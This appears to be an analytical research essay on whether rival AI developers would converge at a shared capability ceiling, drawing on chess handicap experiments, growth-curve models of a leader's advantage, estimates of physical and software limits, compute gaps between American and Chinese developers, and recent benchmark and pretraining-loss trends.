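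These games suggest that a player can make up for having fewer resources only by being more skilled than its opponent. If Leela played a copy of itself and gave up a rook, it would almost certainly lose, because the copy would make far fewer of the mistakes that Leela relies on. Similarly, a developer with much better AI might beat a richer rival. If the rival's AI then caught up, the developer would no longer have better AI to make up for having less money and fewer chips.

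A shared ceiling would therefore help a follower with more resources than the leader, but it could leave a poorer follower in a bad position. The poorer side might even end up worse off than before if better AI had been its only advantage. The chess results don't show how large a skill gap would make up for a given shortage of chips, and Leela's handicap versions are unusually good at setting problems for people. But the results count against the idea that equal capability makes everything else unimportant.

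### Do counter-strategies disappear near the top?

A weaker side might still find a strategy that beats the leader's particular way of playing, as paper beats rock. If such counters were common among the best players, a small lead in general skill wouldn't matter much. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) examines how common these counters are at different levels of play.

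The researchers, who worked at DeepMind, suggested that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. The top's height represents general strength, and its width at each level represents the number of strategies that beat each other in cycles, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They expected the top to be widest in the middle and narrow at both ends, because there are few ways to beat nearly everyone and few ways to lose to nearly everyone.

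The paper proves that the wide part exists. In a long game, two programs can use their early moves as a code to identify themselves, then win or lose on purpose according to any pattern their designers chose. The more information the programs can exchange while each can still win or lose, the longer the cycles can be. Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Nobody would use these strategies to win, so we can infer little about strong players from the proof.

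The evidence about strong players comes from experiments. For most of the games, the researchers created about 1,000 artificial players from two standard search methods. They varied how much each player searched, to get a range of strengths, and used different random seeds to make players of the same strength behave differently. They also added some that tried to lose. Every player then faced every other, and the researchers sorted them in three steps:

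1. Find a mixture of players that no single opponent can beat on average.
2. Put the members of that mixture into a group and remove them from the pool.
3. Repeat with the players that remain, until none are left.

The strongest group comes out first. A large group means that players at that level need many different styles to avoid being predictable and beatable. In all nine real-world games, the groups were largest at medium strength and shrank towards the top, though not always to a single style. Even on a three-by-three Go board, the best players needed some variety. For StarCraft II, a computer war game, the researchers used programs from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar instead of creating their own.

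This supports part of the ceiling argument. If counter-strategies become rare near the top, two systems of almost equal strength should get similar results against almost everyone. But that rarity also means a slightly weaker system can't easily beat the leader by choosing a style the leader handles badly, which may be one reason Stockfish has been so hard to dislodge.

It's doubtful that the result applies to real-world competition. The researchers chose games that people play for fun, and such games usually reward practice. They also tested Blotto, where the groups instead kept growing towards the top because stronger players had to mix more ways of dividing their forces. Choosing where to commit limited resources against a rival seems closer to Blotto than to chess.

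The experiments also used a fixed list of strategies in games with fixed rules. In an open-ended contest, somebody can invent a weapon, a product or a method of attack that nobody had listed. The best existing strategies might fail against it, and players who had looked nearly perfect would have to learn new ones. The range of strategies at the top might be narrow again once everyone had adapted, but the invention could affect the outcome before then. Czarnecki and colleagues didn't test this, and their results give little reason to expect a stalemate where invention is possible.

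### Is the world too chaotic for better planning to help?

The best argument that rivals would soon reach a shared ceiling in the real world is that the future is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much with long-range plans. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman made this argument in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* in November 2022. They were asking whether AI systems could outplan humanity, but their reasoning would also apply to rival AI systems.

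Barak and Edelman think that running a company or a country is like forecasting the weather, because the results depend on huge numbers of people who are hard to predict. Complicated weather models clearly beat simple rules over the next few days but eventually do little better than the average for the time of year. If the comparison holds, a moderately capable planner would do about as well over long periods as an extremely capable one. The ceiling on long-range strategy would be low enough for every serious competitor to reach.

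As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests. The heads of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.2 for doctors. They argue that if long-term leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, the top jobs would go to people with much higher scores.

This is weak evidence. Companies also choose their leaders for experience, contacts and other abilities that the tests don't measure, and they don't always choose well. The leaders still scored well above average, which doesn't suggest that ability is useless to them. And we can't infer much about an AI system far outside the human range from differences within it.

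The comparison to weather has a more serious problem. Chaos erases the effects of early events in systems that keep returning to the same range of conditions, as the weather does. Wealth and technology have instead grown for centuries, and early gains can last and make later gains easier. A planner can know that more factories and better chips will probably be useful without predicting the details of the next twenty years.

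A defender of Barak and Edelman could reply that a simple rule can capture this, because any competent planner can handle the predictable part of the future and no one can predict the rest. That seems plausible, and it would make rivals equally good at long-range planning, but not equally powerful. If the best simple rule is to build up resources early and reinvest them, every rival can follow it, and the one that starts with more resources will still have more.

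Barak and Edelman also limit their claim to long-range planning. They expect AI to be extremely useful for work with quicker feedback, such as engineering and hacking, where the ceiling could be much higher. A leader in those fields might win without planning better than its rivals. They also suggest that if performance depends mostly on scale, improving AI may be primarily a matter of acquiring resources. In that case, unequal resources could keep both the AI systems and their owners' positions unequal.

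## How does a lead change as both sides near the same limit?

Suppose for now that two developers share a ceiling and have equal resources, so only timing separates them. According to steps 3 and 4 of the ceiling argument, progress slows near the limit and the follower closes the capability gap. In a simple growth model, the follower does eventually close the gap, but the gap grows first and can be widest when the leader reaches the ceiling.

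### The gap rises, then falls

The simplest growth curve with a ceiling is the logistic, or S-curve. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gets it by making one change to exponential growth. If capability A grows in proportion to itself, it never stops growing. Subtracting a term that is tiny at first but rises with the square of A makes growth stop at a level K:

growth per year = rA − rA²/K

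Here r is the growth rate early on, when the limit hardly matters. If t is the number of years since capability passed half of K, the solution is:

A = K / (1 + e^(−rt))

Now let the follower move along the same curve τ years behind the leader. Let s be the time since the moment halfway between the leader passing K/2 and the follower passing it. Subtracting the follower's curve from the leader's gives:

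gap = K × sinh(rτ/2) / (cosh(rs) + cosh(rτ/2))

Sinh and cosh are standard combinations of e^x and e^(−x). The gap peaks at s = 0, because cosh(rs) is the only term that changes over time and it is smallest there. The gap at the peak is K × tanh(rτ/4). On either side of the peak, cosh(rs) grows and the gap shrinks towards zero.

With K = 100, r = 2 a year and a time lead of six months, capability doubles about every four months at first. The two developers then progress as follows (figures are rounded):

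| Years from the peak gap | Leader | Follower | Gap | Follower's shortfall ÷ leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.02 |
| −1 | 18.2 | 7.6 | 10.7 | 1.13 |
| 0 | 62.2 | 37.8 | 24.5 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 92.4 | 81.8 | 10.7 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 97.1 | 1.8 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.71 |

The follower reaches every level exactly six months after the leader, so it never improves faster than the leader did at the same level. It catches up only because the leader has less left to gain as it nears the limit.

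The gap eventually closes on any curve that levels off, as long as the follower stays on the same curve at a fixed delay. The size of the largest gap depends on the curve's shape and the length of the lead. For an S-curve, it depends on r times τ, so faster growth has the same effect as a longer lead. A one-month lead would produce a largest gap of only 4 points. If growth were four times as fast, a six-month lead would produce a largest gap of 76 points.

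This is why Ord expects AI that speeds up AI research to widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. If research went ten times as fast, and the follower got the speed-up six months after the leader, the six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. If both got it at once, perhaps because the follower could rent the leader's AI, the lead would shrink to about 18 days and the capability gap would be no wider than before.

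### What a near-perfect score hides

The last column of the table divides the follower's distance from the ceiling by the leader's. When both are close to the ceiling, the leader's distance is roughly K × e^(−rt). The follower has a delay of τ, so its distance is e^(rτ) times as large, or about 2.7 times in the example. The ratio therefore rises towards 2.7 even as the gap in points shrinks towards zero.

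A small lead could matter a great deal if outcomes depend on rare failures, as when a single undetected software flaw is enough to let an attacker in. Suppose the score is the percentage of flaws in a piece of software that each developer's AI can find. Three years after the peak, the two AIs find 99.85 and 99.59 per cent, a difference of about 0.3 points. In a system with 1,000 flaws, the leader would miss 1.5 on average and the follower about 4. If the misses are independent, the leader has a 22 per cent chance of finding every flaw, and the follower has a 2 per cent chance.

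Ord points out that engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures, which goes to infinity as the percentage of correct answers goes to 100. If the scores in the table are percentages of tasks done correctly, two years after the peak the leader fails once in 91 tasks and the follower once in 34. A year later, the leader fails about once in 670 tasks and the follower about once in 250. The leader's advantage in tasks between failures therefore grows while the scores converge.

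The leader keeps this advantage only under some fairly strict conditions:

- The ceiling has to be perfection. If even the best possible AI missed 2 flaws in every 100, the totals three years after the peak would be 2.15 and 2.41, and the follower would miss only 12 per cent more than the leader.
- The shortfall has to keep shrinking by a constant factor each year. If it shrank in proportion to 1/t instead, a follower six months behind would have 1.2 times the leader's shortfall after three years and 1.05 times after ten.
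- There have to be enough chances to fail. Five years after the peak, the leader would have a 97 per cent chance of finding all 1,000 flaws and the follower 93 per cent. The ratio of their shortfalls is still 2.7, but it has nearly stopped mattering.

The last condition may hold quite often, since people tend to give more reliable systems more to do.

A flat score also doesn't prove that capability has stopped rising. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted a single scale of capability to 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests of AI). They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-curve in the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. On such a curve, the score levels off once the test becomes too easy, even if capability keeps rising steadily. They found that the capability of the most advanced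 models had risen roughly in a straight line while scores on one benchmark after another approached the maximum.

Their estimates put the original GPT-4 at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 at 2.65. On WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, their formula predicts scores of about 83 and 93 per cent, a gap of 10 points. On a test with the same slope but a difficulty halfway between the two models' estimates, the gap would be 26 points. So when rivals' scores converge near 100 per cent, they may have reached a shared ceiling, or the test may just be too easy to distinguish them.

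Whether a lead is growing can depend on the scale used to measure it. Ord points out that Elo ratings are logarithms of the odds of winning. If two engines gain rating points at the same steady rate, the gap in their ratings never changes. But their odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, so the difference between those odds keeps growing. The time lead, meaning how long the trailing engine takes to reach the leader's current level, is the same on either scale, so it is safer to compare.

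### When growth accelerates before the ceiling

Under plain exponential growth, a constant time lead gives a constant ratio. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of the American economy, eight times the size of Britain's, which would stay eight times as large if both grew at the same rate. But growth might accelerate once AI can do the work of producing more growth. Forethought models this with a hyperbolic curve:

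Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the starting size and k sets the pace of growth. The curve goes to infinity at time 1/(kY₀), so whoever starts larger gets there sooner.

The same equation can describe two AI developers. If the leader starts at 1 and the follower at 0.8, with k = 0.5 a year, the leader's date is two years away and the follower's is two and a half, so the time lead is again six months. With a ceiling of 100 that stops growth abruptly, the leader reaches the ceiling after about 1.98 years, when the follower is at 3.8. The leader began 25 per cent ahead but is now 26 times as capable as the follower, a gap of 96 points.

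The follower then takes six months to catch up, and most of its gain comes at the very end. A month before reaching the ceiling it is still at only 19, and a week before, it is at 51. The ceiling does make the two equal, but only after the gap between them has been at its largest. The same happens if growth tapers off in proportion to the room left below the ceiling instead of stopping abruptly. In that case, the follower is still at only about 5 when the leader passes 99.

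A higher ceiling widens the gap. With a ceiling of 10, the leader would be 3.5 times as capable as the follower on reaching it, and with a ceiling of 1,000, about 250 times. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) also link higher limits to larger gaps, because progress has more time to accelerate. They think a frontrunner could pull very far ahead in a large enough software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software on a fixed stock of chips. They find it fairly plausible either that such an explosion would slow down after about a thousandfold gain or that it would continue past a millionfold. Followers would be much safer if it slowed down sooner.

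Nobody expects capability to become infinite, and Ord thinks even the approach to infinity is harder than these models suggest. Each round of improvement takes time, whether to train a new model or test a new design. For the curve to become vertical, the length of each round would have to keep shrinking towards zero. If the rounds have a minimum length, growth may speed up for a while, settle into a very fast exponential and finally level off.

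The leader's advantage can still become very large on this path. A six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. The advantage grows as long as the growth rate rises and the time lead doesn't shrink.

Copying could easily shrink the lead, and Forethought treats this as the most convincing objection to its own argument. Trade also matters, since partners grow together. In Forethought's example, the United States has 25 per cent of world output and could not outgrow a trading bloc made up of everyone else. The hyperbolic curves describe two sides that develop separately, which is probably their least realistic feature.

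### Alone at the ceiling

Whatever level counts as being at the ceiling, the leader gets there τ before the follower, which is six months in these examples. This is true on both the S-curve and the hyperbolic curve, but the capability gap during those months would be very different. On the S-curve, the follower is already at 97 when the leader passes 99. On the hyperbolic curve, the follower is at 3.8 when the leader reaches 100, and it barely improves for most of the six months.

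In both cases, the inequality is temporary if the leader does nothing with its lead. Forethought considers a country that reaches 90 per cent of world output through a technological lead. Once that country hits the limits of technology, it stops growing and the others catch up, unless it has used its lead to seize resources that the others can't get back.

### Is progress slowing yet?

In these models, the follower starts to catch up only when the leader slows down. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that this slowdown might already be happening. They used data on time horizons. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes on half its attempts. The research group METR had fitted an exponential curve to this data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models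 and put its steepest point at 6 June 2025, already in the past. The S-curve fitted better, but they acknowledged that the data alone couldn't rule out either curve.

They also proposed that capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for the reasoning training added to it. They estimated that the base-model curve had passed its steepest point in November 2024.

Later evidence suggests the opposite. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of this measure and proposed using it to compare developers. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as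 fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded with the curve for Anthropic, a rival developer, whose loss has also been falling.

A sevenfold acceleration is hard to reconcile with the idea that base models started to level off in 2024, although OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and loss is not the same as capability. If the acceleration reflects capability more broadly, the leading developers are still on the part of the curve where a fixed time lead produces a growing gap in capability.

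Even if its dates were wrong, the two-curve model usefully implies that every new technique could start its own S-curve. Rivals might converge as one technique stops producing gains, then separate again when one of them finds the next, so a slowdown would not necessarily mean that the final ceiling was near.

### When the limits differ

All of this assumes that both sides have the same limit, K. If the leader's limit is 100 and the follower's is 80, with the same S-curve (r = 2) and six-month lead, the gap rises to about 33 points, then falls and settles at 20, so the follower never catches up.

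If the limits are swapped so that the follower has the higher one, it overtakes the leader about eleven months after the leader passes its own halfway point. The follower ends up 20 points ahead. The time lead affects the path to the final positions, but the positions themselves depend only on the two sides' limits.

One reason limits can differ is that some developers have more chips. If both sides have the best possible software, a developer with ten times as many chips has ten times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software). Davidson and colleagues estimate that a thousandfold increase in effective compute has recently produced a jump in capability about as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that relationship held all the way to the ceiling, ten times the chips would produce a third of such a jump. Each system would be only modestly better,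 but the developer with more chips could also run many more copies.

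## How high is the ceiling, and would rivals share it?

How far a leader can pull ahead depends partly on how far AI is from its ceiling. If AI is already close, followers can catch up soon. If effective compute could still grow a trillionfold, the ceiling may not affect the race for years. The available estimates are rough, but they strongly favor the second case.

### How much room is left?

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could help to build better AI. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and anything else that makes a system better without more computing power. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more of them. The note estimates how far each loop could raise effective compute:

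| Loop | Room left, in factors of ten | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 12 | Comparison with how efficiently people learn |
| Chip technology | About 2 with current kinds of chip, about 6 in all | Minimum energy needed to erase information |
| Chip production | About 5 on Earth, plus 9 with all the sun's energy | Energy available to run chips |

Twelve factors of ten multiply to a trillion. Adding chip technology brings the total to 18 factors of ten, and adding chip production brings it to 23 on Earth, or 32 using all the energy the sun gives off.

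The chip technology figure has the firmest basis in physics. Under Landauer's limit, one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. If an arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, as Forethought assumes, an ordinary chip could do at most 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips in 2025 did about 10¹³, which leaves room for about a three-million-fold improvement. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go further.

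For chip production, Forethought starts from its estimate that AI used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. It supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could multiply total energy capture by 3,000. Forethought deliberately leaves out regulation and other human constraints, so the result is an upper limit rather than a forecast.

### The software estimate

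Software matters most in a close race because a developer can improve it without waiting for new factories, but the estimate for software is also the weakest. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a range of 6 to 16 factors of ten, starting when AI can do all AI research. By the paper's definition, AI reaches that point when it can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast.

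The first part of the estimate compares such an AI with a person. A human lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Forethought guesses that training the AI would take about 10²⁸, which makes it four factors of ten less efficient, and widens this to between two and six. The second part asks how much better than human learning the best possible learning could be:

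| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Far more data for a brain-sized system | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending all the learning time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better material | 3 to 300 times |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the strengths of different people | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
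| Coordinating without language | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying all the low figures gives about four factors of ten, and multiplying all the high ones gives about fourteen. Forethought cut the top of the range to ten because it considered fourteen extremely high and thought some gains might have been counted twice. The first part adds another two to six factors of ten, for a total of six to sixteen.

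That single cut, a judgement call, removed a factor of 10,000. Several rows of the table are little more than guesses, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also notes that gains this large would far exceed any in the historical record, where the biggest documented improvement in training efficiency was about a hundredfold over three years.

More recent information might lower the top of the range. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, often far fewer. If the first AI to automate research needed only 10²⁶, it would be two factors of ten less efficient than a person instead of four, and the range would be 6 to 12. The ceiling would be unchanged, but developers would already be closer to it. This figure comes from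 one company and covers single training runs, without the experiments behind them.

Forethought then simulated the climb to the ceiling with a fixed stock of chips. The simulation's most important parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. While r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, but progress slows once r drops below 1. In the model, r falls steadily with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling.

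The median starting value of r is 1.2, so r drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, measured in doublings. At the highest value the paper considers, 3.6, progress keeps accelerating for 72 per cent of the way. So even a very distant ceiling could start to slow the leader early, and a follower at a fixed delay would then start to narrow the ratio between them. But this assumes that r falls in a straight line, which the paper says could easily be wrong in either direction.

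Effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Forethought counts each factor of ten as one year of progress. Its simulations gave these probabilities:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

Forethought has little confidence in the exact numbers, and its estimates are cautious because it assumed that developers would add no chips as they progressed. Even so, the nearest ceiling in its range is six years' worth of progress away. Reaching it within a year must be less likely than making three years' worth of progress in that time, so its probability in the model is below 60 per cent. For at least the first year, the gap between rivals would therefore probably depend more on how fast they progressed than on where the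 ceiling was.

In *Updates from METR report*, Forethought researcher Davidson (2026) moderately raised his estimate of how likely such an explosion is. AI labour had already made research about twice as fast without a shortage of computing power holding it back. He still thinks a shortage could slow research later, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

### Which limits would be the same for everyone?

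Landauer's limit is the same for every developer. The best possible algorithms could also be the same for everyone, since nothing physical stops one developer from using a method another has found. If these were the only limits, step 2 of the ceiling argument would probably hold.

Two developers can both run the best software, but they would have to split the solar energy that reaches the Earth. The five factors of ten for chip production are therefore a total for everyone, and whoever expands first may leave less for the rest.

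A rival that copied the leader's methods exactly could also gain less from them if it had less computing power. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses algorithms that help a little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In its made-up example, a method multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by 4 in a run of 10²⁵. If two developers train at those scales, the method increases the larger one's advantage in effective compute from 100,000 times to about 364,000 times. Davidson does not apply this to rivalry between developers; he asks whether such algorithms would hold back an intelligence explosion, and thinks the effect is small.

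No one yet knows how much computing power the best AI will need. 机器之心 reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any one training run. He also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic training data all use it. If both claims are right, a poorer developer could afford to train a leading system once it knew how, but might struggle to work out how.

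Computing resources are already unequal. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026), who work with the research group Epoch AI, examined one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much heat these could rem, and from that estimated how much power the computers could use. They combined this estimate with Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

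Cottier and Bye estimate that the Horinger site has a working capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The range is 3 to 12 per cent if only the uncertainty about Horinger is counted. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

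The 7 per cent figure covers only one Chinese site, Horinger, so it doesn't compare China's total computing power with America's. Cottier and Bye think that two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips, equal in estimated performance to about 690,000 H100s, or more than eight times what is running at Horinger. Chinese companies also rent computing capacity abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this at about one million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 capacity is nearly as large as Colossus 2, but a foreign supplier or government could cut it off.

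The difference in resources may last. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei's chips to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up, mainly because of American export controls. One gap can also widen while another narrows. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, will shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. It projects that Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of that memory will grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period.

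Fourteen times the computing power is a little over one factor of ten, much less than the 6 to 16 factors of ten that software might add. If two developers both had the best possible software, the larger one would be ahead by less than half the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, based on the previous section's rough conversion, though it could also run fourteen times as many copies of its AI.

### Ceilings in forecasting and persuasion

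AI's ability at a particular task may have a much lower ceiling than its ability in general. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, rivals could soon become equal at two skills that matter a great deal in a struggle for power.

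Forecasting does have a ceiling, which the usual way of scoring it makes easy to see. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If an event has a true chance p, given everything anyone could know, and the forecast is f, the expected score is:

expected score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

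No forecaster can avoid the first term. For an event with an 80 per cent chance, a perfect forecaster expects to score 0.16. One who says 70 per cent expects 0.17, which is almost as good, and one who says 50 per cent expects 0.25.

A small difference in score can still be worth a lot of money. Suppose the better forecaster can bet on 100 separate events like this one at prices that imply a 70 per cent chance. Its money would grow fastest over the long run if it staked a third of the total each time. With 80 wins and 20 losses, it would finish with about 13 times its starting money. Real markets would adjust long before then, but the example shows why nearly equal forecasters needn't profit equally.

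The ceiling also depends on information. If one side has private data that lets it put the chance of some events at 95 per cent, its best possible score on those events is under 0.05. A rival without the data could not match that score, however intelligent it was.

Persuasion has no comparable formula. Its limit depends on the listeners, some of whom won't change their minds whatever anyone says. Two rivals might reach the same limit in a single conversation, but the one with more chips could hold many more conversations at once.

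A contest between AI and trained people can test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but it can't show where the ceiling is, because two sides with equal scores might both be at the limit or both be far below it. A more informative test is whether scores still rise with better models, or with more time for the same model to think. The time-odds matches did this for chess, and the gains from extra thinking shrank as engines got stronger.

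### Is progress slowing?

Benchmarks are a poor way to look for a general ceiling, since scores level off once a test becomes too easy. Faulty questions can make this happen even sooner. If 3 per cent of the official answers are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will score 97 per cent.

A high score doesn't prove that the underlying task is finished either. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix problems in real software projects. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. A test's rules also affect the trend it records. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four capability measures began rising faster around the time that developers introduced reasoning models. The fourth, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools,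 rose in a straight line. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the skills AI needs for AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved.

Pretraining loss, the measure OpenAI published in November 2026, has no fixed list of tasks that a model could finish. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that a model reads some text and assigns a probability to each piece that might come next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has 0.732. The typical probability given to the correct next piece (the geometric mean) therefore rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 48 per cent for the unreleased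 model.

Loss has a floor, because nobody can predict some parts of a text from what came before. Loss should fall more and more slowly as it nears that floor, but Cotra and Denain calculated a sevenfold acceleration for OpenAI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. It adds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

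Shortly before this acceleration, the same record could have been mistaken for evidence of a ceiling. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Capability kept rising because developers were improving reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practise solving problems. As Kaplan points out, loss doesn't depend on this stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had practically the same loss, but 机器之心 reports that they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the later o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

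The same weakness makes it hard to know what the recent acceleration means. Techkoll reports that two broad capability indexes, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no matching change in early 2026. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they work through a problem in a long written answer. Gains in that skill could have kept the indexes rising steadily while loss was flat. This is a hypothesis, but neither the loss nor the indexes suggest that progress is slowing.

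The acceleration could also be partly an illusion. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. The blog doubts this but accepts that it is possible, because OpenAI admits it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation. It suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power within a few months. The steep fall would then be OpenAI catching up with where it should have been, and would end once it had used up the backlog.

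The next few models should help settle this. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. If loss keeps falling at its 2026 rate of 0.156 a year, it will go from 0.732 to that range in roughly two and a half to four months. If loss levels off well above that range, gw's explanation will look much more plausible, although another flat stretch, like the last one, would not prove there is a ceiling.

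## Are today's developers converging, and why?

On some tests, today's developers are converging. On most broad measures, the best open-weight and Chinese models are still about three to eight months behind the leading American ones, and the leaders are not slowing down. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can download and run the models, while developers of closed models keep the parameters private and sell access. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the gap between open and closed models largely overlaps with the gap between Chinese and American ones.

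### The leading laboratories

The top AI model rarely stays ahead for long. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

The scores are close too. In data from May 2026, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 156 and Meta's Muse Spark at 155. The four-point spread is about half the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and the error ranges overlap.

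Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of AI models, found a wider spread in late October on version 5 of its Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57, but Google's best model scored 50. The ranking also depends on the type of work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first across 11 fields, from chip design to law, but thought it was bad at software engineering.

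### How far behind are the open models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each major open-weight release, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. The scores are from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale.

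On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but the lag has grown by a day each day because no open-weight model has beaten K3.1 Pro. Lags at release have no obvious trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95.

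These figures measure how long ago the leading models reached the follower's current level. Nobody yet knows how long open-weight models will take to reach the 368 points of the current leader, Claude Fable 5.2. A short lag can also coincide with a large gap in capability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) pointed out that in June the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. But it scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, while the best closed model scored 60.

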